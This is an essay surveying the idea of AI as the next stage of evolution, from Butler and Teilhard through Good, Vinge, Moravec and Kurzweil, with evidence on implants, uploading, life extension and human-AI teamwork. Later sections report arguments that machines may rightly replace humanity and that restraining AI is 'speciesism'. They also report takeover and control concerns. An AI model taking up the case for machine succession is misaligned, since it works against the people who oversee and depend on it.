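# Whether advanced AI could be a next step in evolution and carry humanity past its limits

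## What the claim says and where it came from

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could be a next step in evolution is older than the computer. Its supporters hold that tools and machines now continue the history of life, much faster than before, and that machines more capable than people will be its next stage. Some of them expect such machines to help people exceed the limits of the human brain and body. Others expect machines to replace humanity, which a few of them welcome and others dread. Writers on the subject use "evolution" to mean anything from the spread of a gene to general improvement, which causes much of the disagreement. The biological sense is the narrowest and the easiest to test.

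### Natural selection and its conditions

Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how much they reproduce because of those traits. The American biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970. In *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far selection can explain the development of AI, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich write that his version is still the most influential.

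Antibiotic resistance illustrates the three conditions. A few of the bacteria in an infected patient carry a mutation that protects them from a drug (variation). They pass the mutation to their daughter cells when they divide (heredity), and while the patient takes the drug they leave more descendants than the other bacteria do (a difference in reproduction). Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, each dose kills 999 in every thousand of the others, and the survivors grow back between doses. About one bacterium in a thousand is then resistant after one dose, about half are after two, and nearly all are after three. If any one condition were missing, resistance would not spread this way. For instance, if the survivors had only been dormant when the drug arrived, their offspring would inherit no protection and would be as easy to kill as the original bacteria.

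Lewontin's conditions don't refer to genes, or even to life, so biologists can look for other things that meet them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey gives the example of honeybee colonies. Colonies differ from one another and produce daughter colonies, which resemble the parent because they descend from a single queen. Selection therefore acts on whole colonies as well as on single bees. Any population that meets the three conditions is a Darwinian population, whatever it is made of. A unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole, such as a cell, a bee or (on this view) a colony, is an evolutionary individual.

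The conditions also don't require progress. A trait spreads because its bearers leave more descendants in the surroundings they live in. Drug-resistant bacteria do better than others while the drug is present, but that doesn't make them a higher form of life.

A population can meet the conditions well or badly. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in an abstract space with several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria under an antibiotic are a textbook case. Empires are a marginal case, since they grow and shrink according to their strengths but have no clear moments of reproduction. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without any source of new variants. Inheritance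 has to be very faithful but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich report that in complex cells, at most about one DNA letter in ten billion changes per generation.

When they apply this framework to AI, Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how directed the changes are. Mutation is blind, so a bacterium's need for resistance does nothing to bring about the right mutation. An engineer who alters a wing or a computer program has some idea of what the alteration will do, and can jump to a new design without the small steps in between. Engineers also borrow from rival firms, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. They can also return to an abandoned idea. *Machine Evolution*, an essay in Humanist Perspectives, points out that a gene lost from a population, by contrast, returns only if the same mutation happens again. On this account, technology evolves by natural selection to a degree,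 and that degree falls as people plan more of the changes.

### Culture, major transitions and machine intelligence

Most technology is part of cultural evolution, the change over time in the ideas, skills and tools that people learn from one another. Charles Darwin applied selection to languages, and researchers have since worked out in detail how learned traits spread. Because people can learn from anyone, not only their parents, culture can change many times within one lifetime.

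A major transition is a rare event in the history of life that changes how information is passed on or what counts as an individual. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its standard form. Their examples include the joining of genes into chromosomes, the merger of two free-living microbes into the first complex cell, and the origin of many-celled bodies. They also counted humans, with their language, as the product of a major transition. Rainey is more careful, because a new way of storing information need not produce a new evolutionary individual. Writing, for example, changed what people could pass on, but literate people still reproduce in separate families. Anyone who calls AI the next major transition therefore has to specify which kind of change they mean.

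Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, including organised groups of experts, at nearly all of these tasks.

### The claim from 1863 to 1993

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Less than four years later, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time, and noted that machines had developed quickly while plants and animals changed slowly. He thought watches were likely to drive clocks to extinction. He also wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", which would replace humans as rulers of the earth.

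The letter is ironic, but Butler thought about the mechanism with some care. He observed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, which makes the process more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. He also saw that machines could not yet reproduce without human help, so he predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that machines would treat them well because they would need people to build, feed and mend them. Yet he then called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had begun.

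Two years later Butler argued the reverse. *Lucubratio Ebria*, also published in The Press and presented as a vision brought on by a late glass of whisky, called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures with a future of their own. Butler now saw them as extra limbs through which the human organism goes on developing. His examples included an umbrella, a pocket-book that serves as memory and a railway train that five hundred people own at once. He drew the awkward conclusion that a rich man, who has far more of these limbs than a poor one, differs from him more in physical organisation than the supposed races of mankind differ from each other. Butler had now stated both main versions of the claim, replacement by machines and growth through them.

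The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin turned the idea into a theory of history. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he argued that inheritance in human beings had moved from the chromosomes to education. He noted that a young otter put in water knows at once what to do, while a baboon born in captivity blunders when set free because it has not been taught. Human beings rely on learning much more than baboons do, and pass it on through schools, libraries and laws. Together with machines, including the new electronic computers, these made up what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the planet that was starting to work as a collective brain. In *The Transformation and Continuation in Man of the Mechanism of Evolution* (1951), he wrote that "the artificial takes over from the natural and continues it." He compared evolution to an aircraft that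 gathers speed along the runway and then flies, continuing the same journey by a different means.

In the 1951 essay, Teilhard found "survival of the fittest" too vague and too relative, and proposed replacing "fittest" with "most complex". This change matters a good deal for what came later because it gives evolution a direction, which makes it possible to speak of a next step and to expect it to be a higher one. Teilhard had to add that direction because the three conditions of natural selection don't supply one.

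Julian Huxley, an English biologist whom Teilhard cites with approval, wanted humans to direct evolution. In *Transhumanism* (1957), he wrote that mankind had become "managing director" of evolution without asking for the job or being able to refuse it. He believed that the species could transcend itself and reach an existence as different from the present one as ours is from Peking man's. He proposed to do this through education, better surroundings, limits on population growth and the study of spiritual experience, though later writers who kept the name transhumanism proposed other methods. Machines play no part in Huxley's essay, and its definition of transhumanism begins with "man remaining man".

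The science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke made this claim on BBC television in September 1964. Thier (2024), in *A British sci-fi writer correctly predicted almost everything about modern living*, quotes the broadcast at length. Clarke said that organic evolution had about come to its end and that mechanical evolution, thousands of times faster, was beginning. Machines would start to think and would "completely outthink their makers". He did not find this depressing, since modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals and "we presume we're an improvement". The difficulty with this argument is that the judgment comes from the side that did the replacing.

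Mathematicians separately reached Clarke's point about machines outthinking people, with hardly any help from biology. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make,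 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument does not depend on the date, but it requires that more intelligence keep producing large gains in machine design, which he took for granted. He also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He mentioned evolution in an aside, writing that, speaking "metaphysically", one might consider understanding to be the purpose of evolution (reproduced on the page *Irving John Good* in the online library organism.earth).

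Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the two traditions in *Mind Children* (1988). The book argues that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring, inheriting its culture instead of its genes. Moravec also tried to estimate when they would arrive by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a workshop in August 1992 that showed how uncertain such comparisons were. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally supposed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion.

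In a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that humans would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that it could come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing models of human affairs would stop working.

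Vinge expected such a sharp break mainly because of an evolutionary analogy. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. He listed human extinction among the possible results and thought that competition between states and firms would make the change impossible to forbid.

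### The argument in four premises

These writers agree on less than they seem to. Four separate premises run through what they wrote:

1. Technological change continues biological evolution.
2. Processes of this kind accelerate.
3. Machines will pass the limits of human ability.
4. The next step is one to welcome.

Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, technology came out of biological evolution and now produces new abilities faster than genes do. This is hard to deny, but little follows from it. On the strong reading, both work by the same mechanism, so what biologists know about selection also applies to machines. The astronomer Martin Rees accepts only the weak reading. He told the Academy of Achievement, an American educational organisation, that people will probably start a new electronic phase of evolution, which will proceed by design rather than Darwinian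 selection.

Butler and Clarke claimed only that technology moves faster than biology. Premise 2 also requires the pace to keep rising. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that this happens because each stage supplies tools for the next, and he treats biology and technology as one continuous example of it.

Turing and Good show that premise 3 does not depend on a theory of evolution. Conversely, Huxley believed in a next stage of human evolution but did not include machines in it. Vinge accepted the first three premises, in his own terms, but did not assert the fourth. Premise 4 is a value judgment, so evidence for the other three cannot establish it. A next step in evolution can be harmful to others, as drug resistance in bacteria is to patients.

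Four present-day views combine the premises in different ways. Holders of the merger view, that people will pass their limits by joining with machines, accept all four premises and welcome the next step because people will be part of it. Holders of the successor view, that machines may rightly take humanity's place, also accept all four but would welcome the step even if no people remained. The composite view, that people and AI could together become one new evolutionary individual, requires the strong reading of premise 1, does not require premises 2 and 3, and does not settle premise 4. Holders of the danger view accept premises 1 and 3, usually accept premise 2, and reject premise 4. They argue that if AI systems come under natural selection, those that are good at spreading will spread, whether or not they are good for people.

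## The view that people will pass their limits by joining with machines

The merger view goes back to Butler's second letter, which treated machines as extra limbs of the human body. Its best-known defender today is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked on language technology at Google. Kurzweil agrees that machines will far exceed the human brain, but he doesn't think people will be left behind, because he expects the machines to become part of them.

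### The six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order". He divides the history of the universe into six epochs and argues that each one used the information-processing methods of the last to produce the next:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms form and join into molecules, which can hold complex information.
2. Biology: DNA stores the instructions for building an organism, and offspring inherit them.
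3. Brains: animals process information within their own lifetimes.
4. Technology: people store and process information outside their heads, on anything from papyrus to hard drives.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. The spread of this merged intelligence through the universe, reorganising matter into computers as it goes.

Kurzweil places the present in the fourth epoch. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes a demanding form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. He has predicted since 1999 that this will happen by 2029. To show how much faster progress is in the fourth epoch than in the third, he notes that evolution added about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months.

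Kurzweil uses "evolution" to cover much more than natural selection. Atoms don't reproduce, so natural selection can't act in the first of his six epochs. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he measures order by how well information fits a purpose, which he takes to be survival in biology and whatever people want in technology. The six epochs are therefore a history of information processing. What biologists know about selection lends them little support, so Kurzweil's forecast has to rest on the engineering.

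The 2001 essay describes the coming change as a shift from biological thinking to "a hybrid combining biological and nonbiological thinking". This makes Kurzweil's singularity milder than Vinge's. Both expect change to become too fast for unaided people to follow, but he thinks enhanced people will keep up because their minds will be speeding up too.

He also insists that the resulting civilisation will remain human, even when most of its intelligence is not biological. The 2005 book gives two reasons: machine intelligence will derive from human brains and human knowledge, and the defining quality of the species is that it tries to reach beyond its limits. The second reason is too broad, because any successor that kept expanding its abilities would count as human, even a civilisation made up entirely of machines after every person had died.

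Kurzweil concedes that some people will refuse enhancement. He expects superhuman intelligences to seem like devoted servants to them, and says serving them will take up only a trivial part of the machines' power. These people would live well, but only as long as minds they couldn't understand chose to look after them.

### The limits and the timetable

Kurzweil has several separate limits in mind, and proposes a different way past each.

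| Limit | Kurzweil's account of it | Proposed way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow neurons | Neurons work at several hundred cycles a second, computer chips at several billion | AI assistants now, direct links between brain and computer later |
| Small capacity, including working memory | A skull has room for about 100 trillion connections | Extra layers of artificial neurons, running on remote computers |
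| Knowledge that stays in one head | People share what they know through slow language, while machines can copy it | Skills that a merged mind could download |
| Ageing | Bodies are frail and wear out | Medicines designed by AI, then microscopic robots in the blood |
| Death | A mind is lost with its brain | Copying the mind into a computer |

The most important milestone in Kurzweil's timetable for ageing is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) quotes his 2024 estimate that a person who lives through a year gets back about four months of life expectancy. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that his latest book expected escape velocity by 2030. In an October 2025 lecture, described in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil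 ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he gave a date of roughly 2032. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) gives the same date. Kurzweil doesn't promise immortality, since people would still die in accidents, wars and epidemics.

In the same lecture he predicted that robots the size of molecules would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to remote computers in the cloud. He compared this to having a phone in the brain. He expects human intelligence to have grown a millionfold by 2045. He also defended that date for the singularity on Science Friday when the 2024 book came out.

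### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine, or sends signals the other way. Neuralink, a company founded by Elon Musk, attracts the most attention. Neurotech Reports (2025) counted seven users of its implant in June 2025, far fewer than Blackrock Neurotech, an older rival, had. heise online's *Twelve people have now been implanted with Musk's Neuralink* reported that twelve people had used their implants for more than 15,000 hours over a combined 2,000 days, or about seven and a half hours a day. The Debrief put the total at 21 people in early 2026, and Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* put it at 26 after about two and a half years of human trials. Seven of these people received their implants at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according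 to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

Musk has announced high-volume production of brain implants. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the competitor INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. That would be a large increase for patients, but still far from the coming decade described in Kurzweil's 2024 book, in which people use simple interfaces as they use phones.

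The trials recruit people who are paralysed or have lost their speech, and the implants restore part of what they have lost. Live in the Future cites a typing speed of 40 words a minute from Neuralink's January 2026 report. An English word has about five letters, and each letter carries roughly one bit of information once the context is known, so this is a little over three bits a second. Figures for moving a cursor are higher. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits a second on a test in which its engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

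The engineers' score is close to a general limit on how fast people can express information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated that rate for activities such as typing, speaking, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes. Nearly every estimate was about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion. If they are right, the delay comes almost entirely from the brain's decisions rather than from the fingers. An implant could then make a paralysed person as fast as a healthy one, but it would help a healthy person very little. Zheng and Meister say a healthy person might as well use a telephone.

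Kurzweil could reply that his layers of artificial neurons would take part in the thinking itself, not just speed up typing, so decisions would no longer have to pass through the slow part of the brain. No implant does this yet. Some devices do send signals into the brain, including the cochlear implants that hundreds of thousands of deaf people use to hear, but they deliver sensations and leave the thinking to the person. Nobody knows what pattern of stimulation in the cortex would give someone a new idea or the ability to speak another language.

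One existing technology distantly resembles the robots in the capillaries. *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (Yadav et al., 2025) describes tiny electronic devices that were attached to immune cells and injected into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons. This shows that electronics can reach the brain without surgery. However, the devices were about the size of a cell and could only stimulate the tissue around them. Linking a human cortex to a computer would take a vast number of devices that each record from particular neurons, send the data out through the skull and remain safe for decades.

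### Copying a mind into a computer

Uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, would get past all the limits in the table at once. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several ways to do it. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it thinly, record every neuron and connection, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could follow individual neurons and connections in a living brain, and Chalmers says no such technology is on the horizon.

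Scientists already map brains by slicing them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers first recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what the cells did with how they were wired.

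*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) describes a map of about one cubic millimetre of human brain that took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain has a volume of around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a map of it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes, and someone would still have to correct the errors.

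A map of a brain's wiring is also not yet a working copy of the brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of the fly's brain from its wiring, using simple, nearly identical neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the cells that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Many neuroscientists had expected less from wiring alone. But the model doesn't learn, has no hormones and stores no memories of the experiences of the fly whose brain it came from. A person who wanted to survive as an upload would need those memories above all, and they depend partly on the strength and chemistry of each connection, which a wiring diagram doesn't fully record.

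Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works, but they still don't. He also expected that knowledge to help produce human-level AI, but engineers built today's language models mostly without it. The pace of progress in AI is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress in uploading. AI does help by tracing neurons through images of brain tissue, which used to take people years by hand. But uploading a human would require measurements that no laboratory can make today.

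### Curing disease and extending life

Kurzweil is optimistic about ageing because AI can search through millions of possible drugs. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI systems at the company Insilico Medicine identified the protein that the drug targets and designed the molecule.

Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug on 71 patients in China, who received one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. With so few patients, the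 size of the benefit is very uncertain, and twelve weeks is too short to learn whether the drug prolongs life.

In September 2026 the company announced the first patient in a larger trial, the final Phase 3 stage, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. AI shortened the search for the molecule, but it can't make the patients' lungs deteriorate or recover faster. Kurzweil predicts that simulated trials will replace human ones, which would remove this delay. Regulators still require human trials before they approve a new drug, and a simulation good enough to replace those trials would need much of the biological knowledge they now supply.

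Rentosertib treats one disease, and extending the human lifespan is much harder. People cured of one disease of old age soon develop another. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) estimates that eliminating every form of cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy at birth in the United States.

From about the age of 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a set of treatments halved that risk at every age, a treated person of 78 would face the same risk as an untreated person of 70, so the treatments would postpone death by about eight years. To stop a person's risk from rising at all, medicine would have to cut the death rate at each age by about 8% every year. In rich countries, that rate has typically fallen by 1% or 2% a year.

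Recent gains in life expectancy are smaller than Kurzweil's figure of four months a year. Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, studied the longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy at birth rose by an average of six and a half years, or less than three months a year, and the gains were slowing. Reaching escape velocity by 2032 would require the rate of gain to more than quadruple within a few years. These figures come from before AI had any real effect on medicine, so they can't rule out a sudden improvement.

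Such a jump would probably have to come from treatments that slow ageing itself. Gefen reports that researchers are testing some, including partial reprogramming, which is meant to return damaged cells to a younger state. Most of this work is still in cells, animals or small early studies in people, and much of it targets particular diseases. Kurzweil's favourite example is also a treatment. He has diabetes and told Manoush Zomorodi, a host at the American broadcaster NPR, that he wears an artificial pancreas, which measures his glucose and works out the insulin he needs. The device does a job that his body no longer does well, but it doesn't slow his ageing.

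### People working with AI

AI assistants are the only form of merging that most people can try today. If the merger view is right, a person with an assistant should be able to do things that neither could do alone. Researchers test this by comparing how well the person, the machine and the pair each do the same task.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments. The pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. (Someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of the others.) But the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and on average the people lowered the AI's performance.

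The result depended on which partner was stronger. Working together raised people's scores by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's score by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The bird-watchers knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. The people judging reviews were barely better than chance, so they had no good way of knowing when to overrule it. Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments tested this.

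Medical diagnosis fits the same pattern. Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, an early language model. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 could have matched its score by accepting its answers, but they often didn't accept them.

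All of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's. Newer models may give better explanations, and people may have learned when to trust them. But AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a person lowered the score on tasks where the AI was stronger. A direct link to the brain wouldn't obviously help, because the losses came from people choosing the wrong answer when they could already see the right one.

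A person who has passed a limit should also keep some of the gain when the assistant is switched off. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

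Adults learning a professional skill had similar results. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half of the developers had an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, they scored 50% and the others 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The developers with the assistant had worked hardly faster than those without it. Those who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code.

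Established skills may fade as well, though the evidence is weaker. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

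Professional Go players have fared better with AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their play hardly changed for decades, then rose markedly after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. The players also tried more new moves. They play without a computer's help, so the improvement is in their own skill. They had trained with AI, and they already knew enough about the game to learn from it.

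### Whose limit has moved?

Kurzweil's own figures raise the hardest problem for his view. In the 2024 book he expects that by the time people can connect their brains to the cloud, the nonbiological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. If intelligence grows a millionfold by 2045 and the brain stays as it is, the brain will supply about one millionth of the total. Someone who hires a brilliant lawyer may win every case without learning any law. Supporters of the merger view need to explain why connecting to a far more capable machine would make a person more intelligent, when hiring the lawyer does not.

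In his NPR interview with Zomorodi, Kurzweil said that people won't be sure whether a thought came from their biological or their computational intelligence. He may be right about how it will feel, but people already mistake other people's suggestions for their own ideas, and those ideas still came from someone else.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a better answer in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address where another person would remember it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the job that memory does in other people. Butler had said much the same of the pocket-book in 1865. On this view, a machine that played the right role in a person's thinking would be part of that person's mind,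 even if it were outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds there, and wrote each entry himself after accepting it as true. They were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary. An AI model could meet the first three, but it fails the fourth whenever it produces a conclusion that its user has never considered and couldn't check. If the fourth condition is necessary, the extended mind includes what people have handed over to a machine but leaves out most of what the machine works out for itself. If it isn't, it is difficult to say why a trusted lawyer who can always be reached by phone isn't part of the client's mind too.

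The other reply starts from gradual replacement, in which a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a tiny device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replaces the next one, until none of the originals remain. You would behave normally throughout and say that nothing had changed. Chalmers argues that if your consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would have made the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded slowly, you would at some point have only half of your experiences while sincerely insisting that you had all of them. He concludes that your consciousness would most probably stay, but accepts that those who think consciousness is essentially biological will disagree.

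A person who joined with a machine might not be the same person afterwards. In *Who am I?* (2002), Kurzweil reached conclusions about this that he couldn't reconcile. If someone copied him while he slept, he would wake up as the same man, so the copy would not be him. Destroying the original after making the copy would therefore end his existence. Replacing him gradually would also leave a new Ray and no old one, so it should end his existence too. Yet his body already replaces its molecules within weeks or months, and he didn't believe that he was constantly dying. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he later emphasised that people change their materials all the time and assume that their identity persists.

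Gradual replacement and copying may end in the same state, but only gradual replacement passes through intermediate stages, each closely connected to the one before. Chalmers suggests that these connections may be what keeps a person in existence. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but unsure about sudden uploading. Philosophers are divided on a similar case, in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% thought the traveller would survive and 31% thought the traveller would die.

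Even if gradual replacement works perfectly, it only gives people artificial brains that do what their old ones did. To pass a limit they would have to add something, and the argument about identical replacements doesn't cover additions. Chalmers, who discusses additions only briefly, thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time and each stage continued the psychology of the one before. Growing up is a familiar example. An adult can do far more than they could as a child, but we still say the same person learned to read, because the ability grew out of the child's own memories, interests and efforts.

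By this standard, only some mergers would count as passing a limit. An addition that developed along with a person and worked from that person's memories and aims would be theirs in the way that reading is. An addition that gave the same answers to whoever plugged it in would be more like the lawyer. Several of Kurzweil's proposals are the second kind. He expects machine intelligences to download skills from one another and pool their memories, with a million joining into one and separating again. Two people who drew on the same pool would share nearly all their thinking, and only the small biological part would be certain to differ.

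## The view that machines should succeed humanity

Hans Moravec, like Kurzweil, expected minds to share memories through a common pool, but he concluded that merging with machines would make no lasting difference. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson (2000) posted to a mailing list, Moravec argued that competition would keep reshaping every surviving mind until nothing of the original remained, so machines that began as copies of people would end up just like machines that didn't. He thought people should embrace the change, partly because slowing it would leave them less prepared for competitors.

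This reasoning leads from the merger view to the successor view. If the human part of a merged mind will gradually disappear anyway, there is less reason to insist on including it.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the succession of humans by machines a "genetic takeover". He argued that culture still needs human beings, but that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

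In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to calculate each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. Moravec treated the whole brain as equivalent to 10,000 retinas, a compromise between comparing them by neuron count and by volume, which gave ten trillion instructions a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. They reached it in about half that time but couldn't think like people, so speed alone was not enough.

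Moravec wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He hoped to join the machines, though he came to believe that joining them would make no difference in the end.

### The case for giving way

Supporters of the successor view start from different places, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

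1. Humanity is one stage in a long process, not its end.
2. What matters about people is their minds, and the value that minds make possible, not their species.
3. Machines could have far more of what matters.
4. Holding machines back for humanity's sake is therefore favouritism.

Rees, an astronomer, points out in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life* that the Sun is less than halfway through its life, and suggests that humans may not even be the halfway stage in the growth of complexity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning, described a similar progression in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the universe has four great stages, from dust to stars to life and now to things that living beings design.

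Sutton sees the newest stage as a change from copying to design. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, whereas someone who understood intelligence could build a mind and alter it at will. By Sutton's definition, present-day AI is closer to copying than to design. Engineers design the training process and can copy the trained model perfectly, but they can't explain most of what happens inside it.

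The idea that minds matter more than species has some support in ordinary morality. Most people would think it wrong to torture an alien that could feel pain. Google's co-founder Larry Page applied the same idea to AI in 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over, according to Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The word comes from debates about animals, where it means favouring one's own species just because it is one's own.

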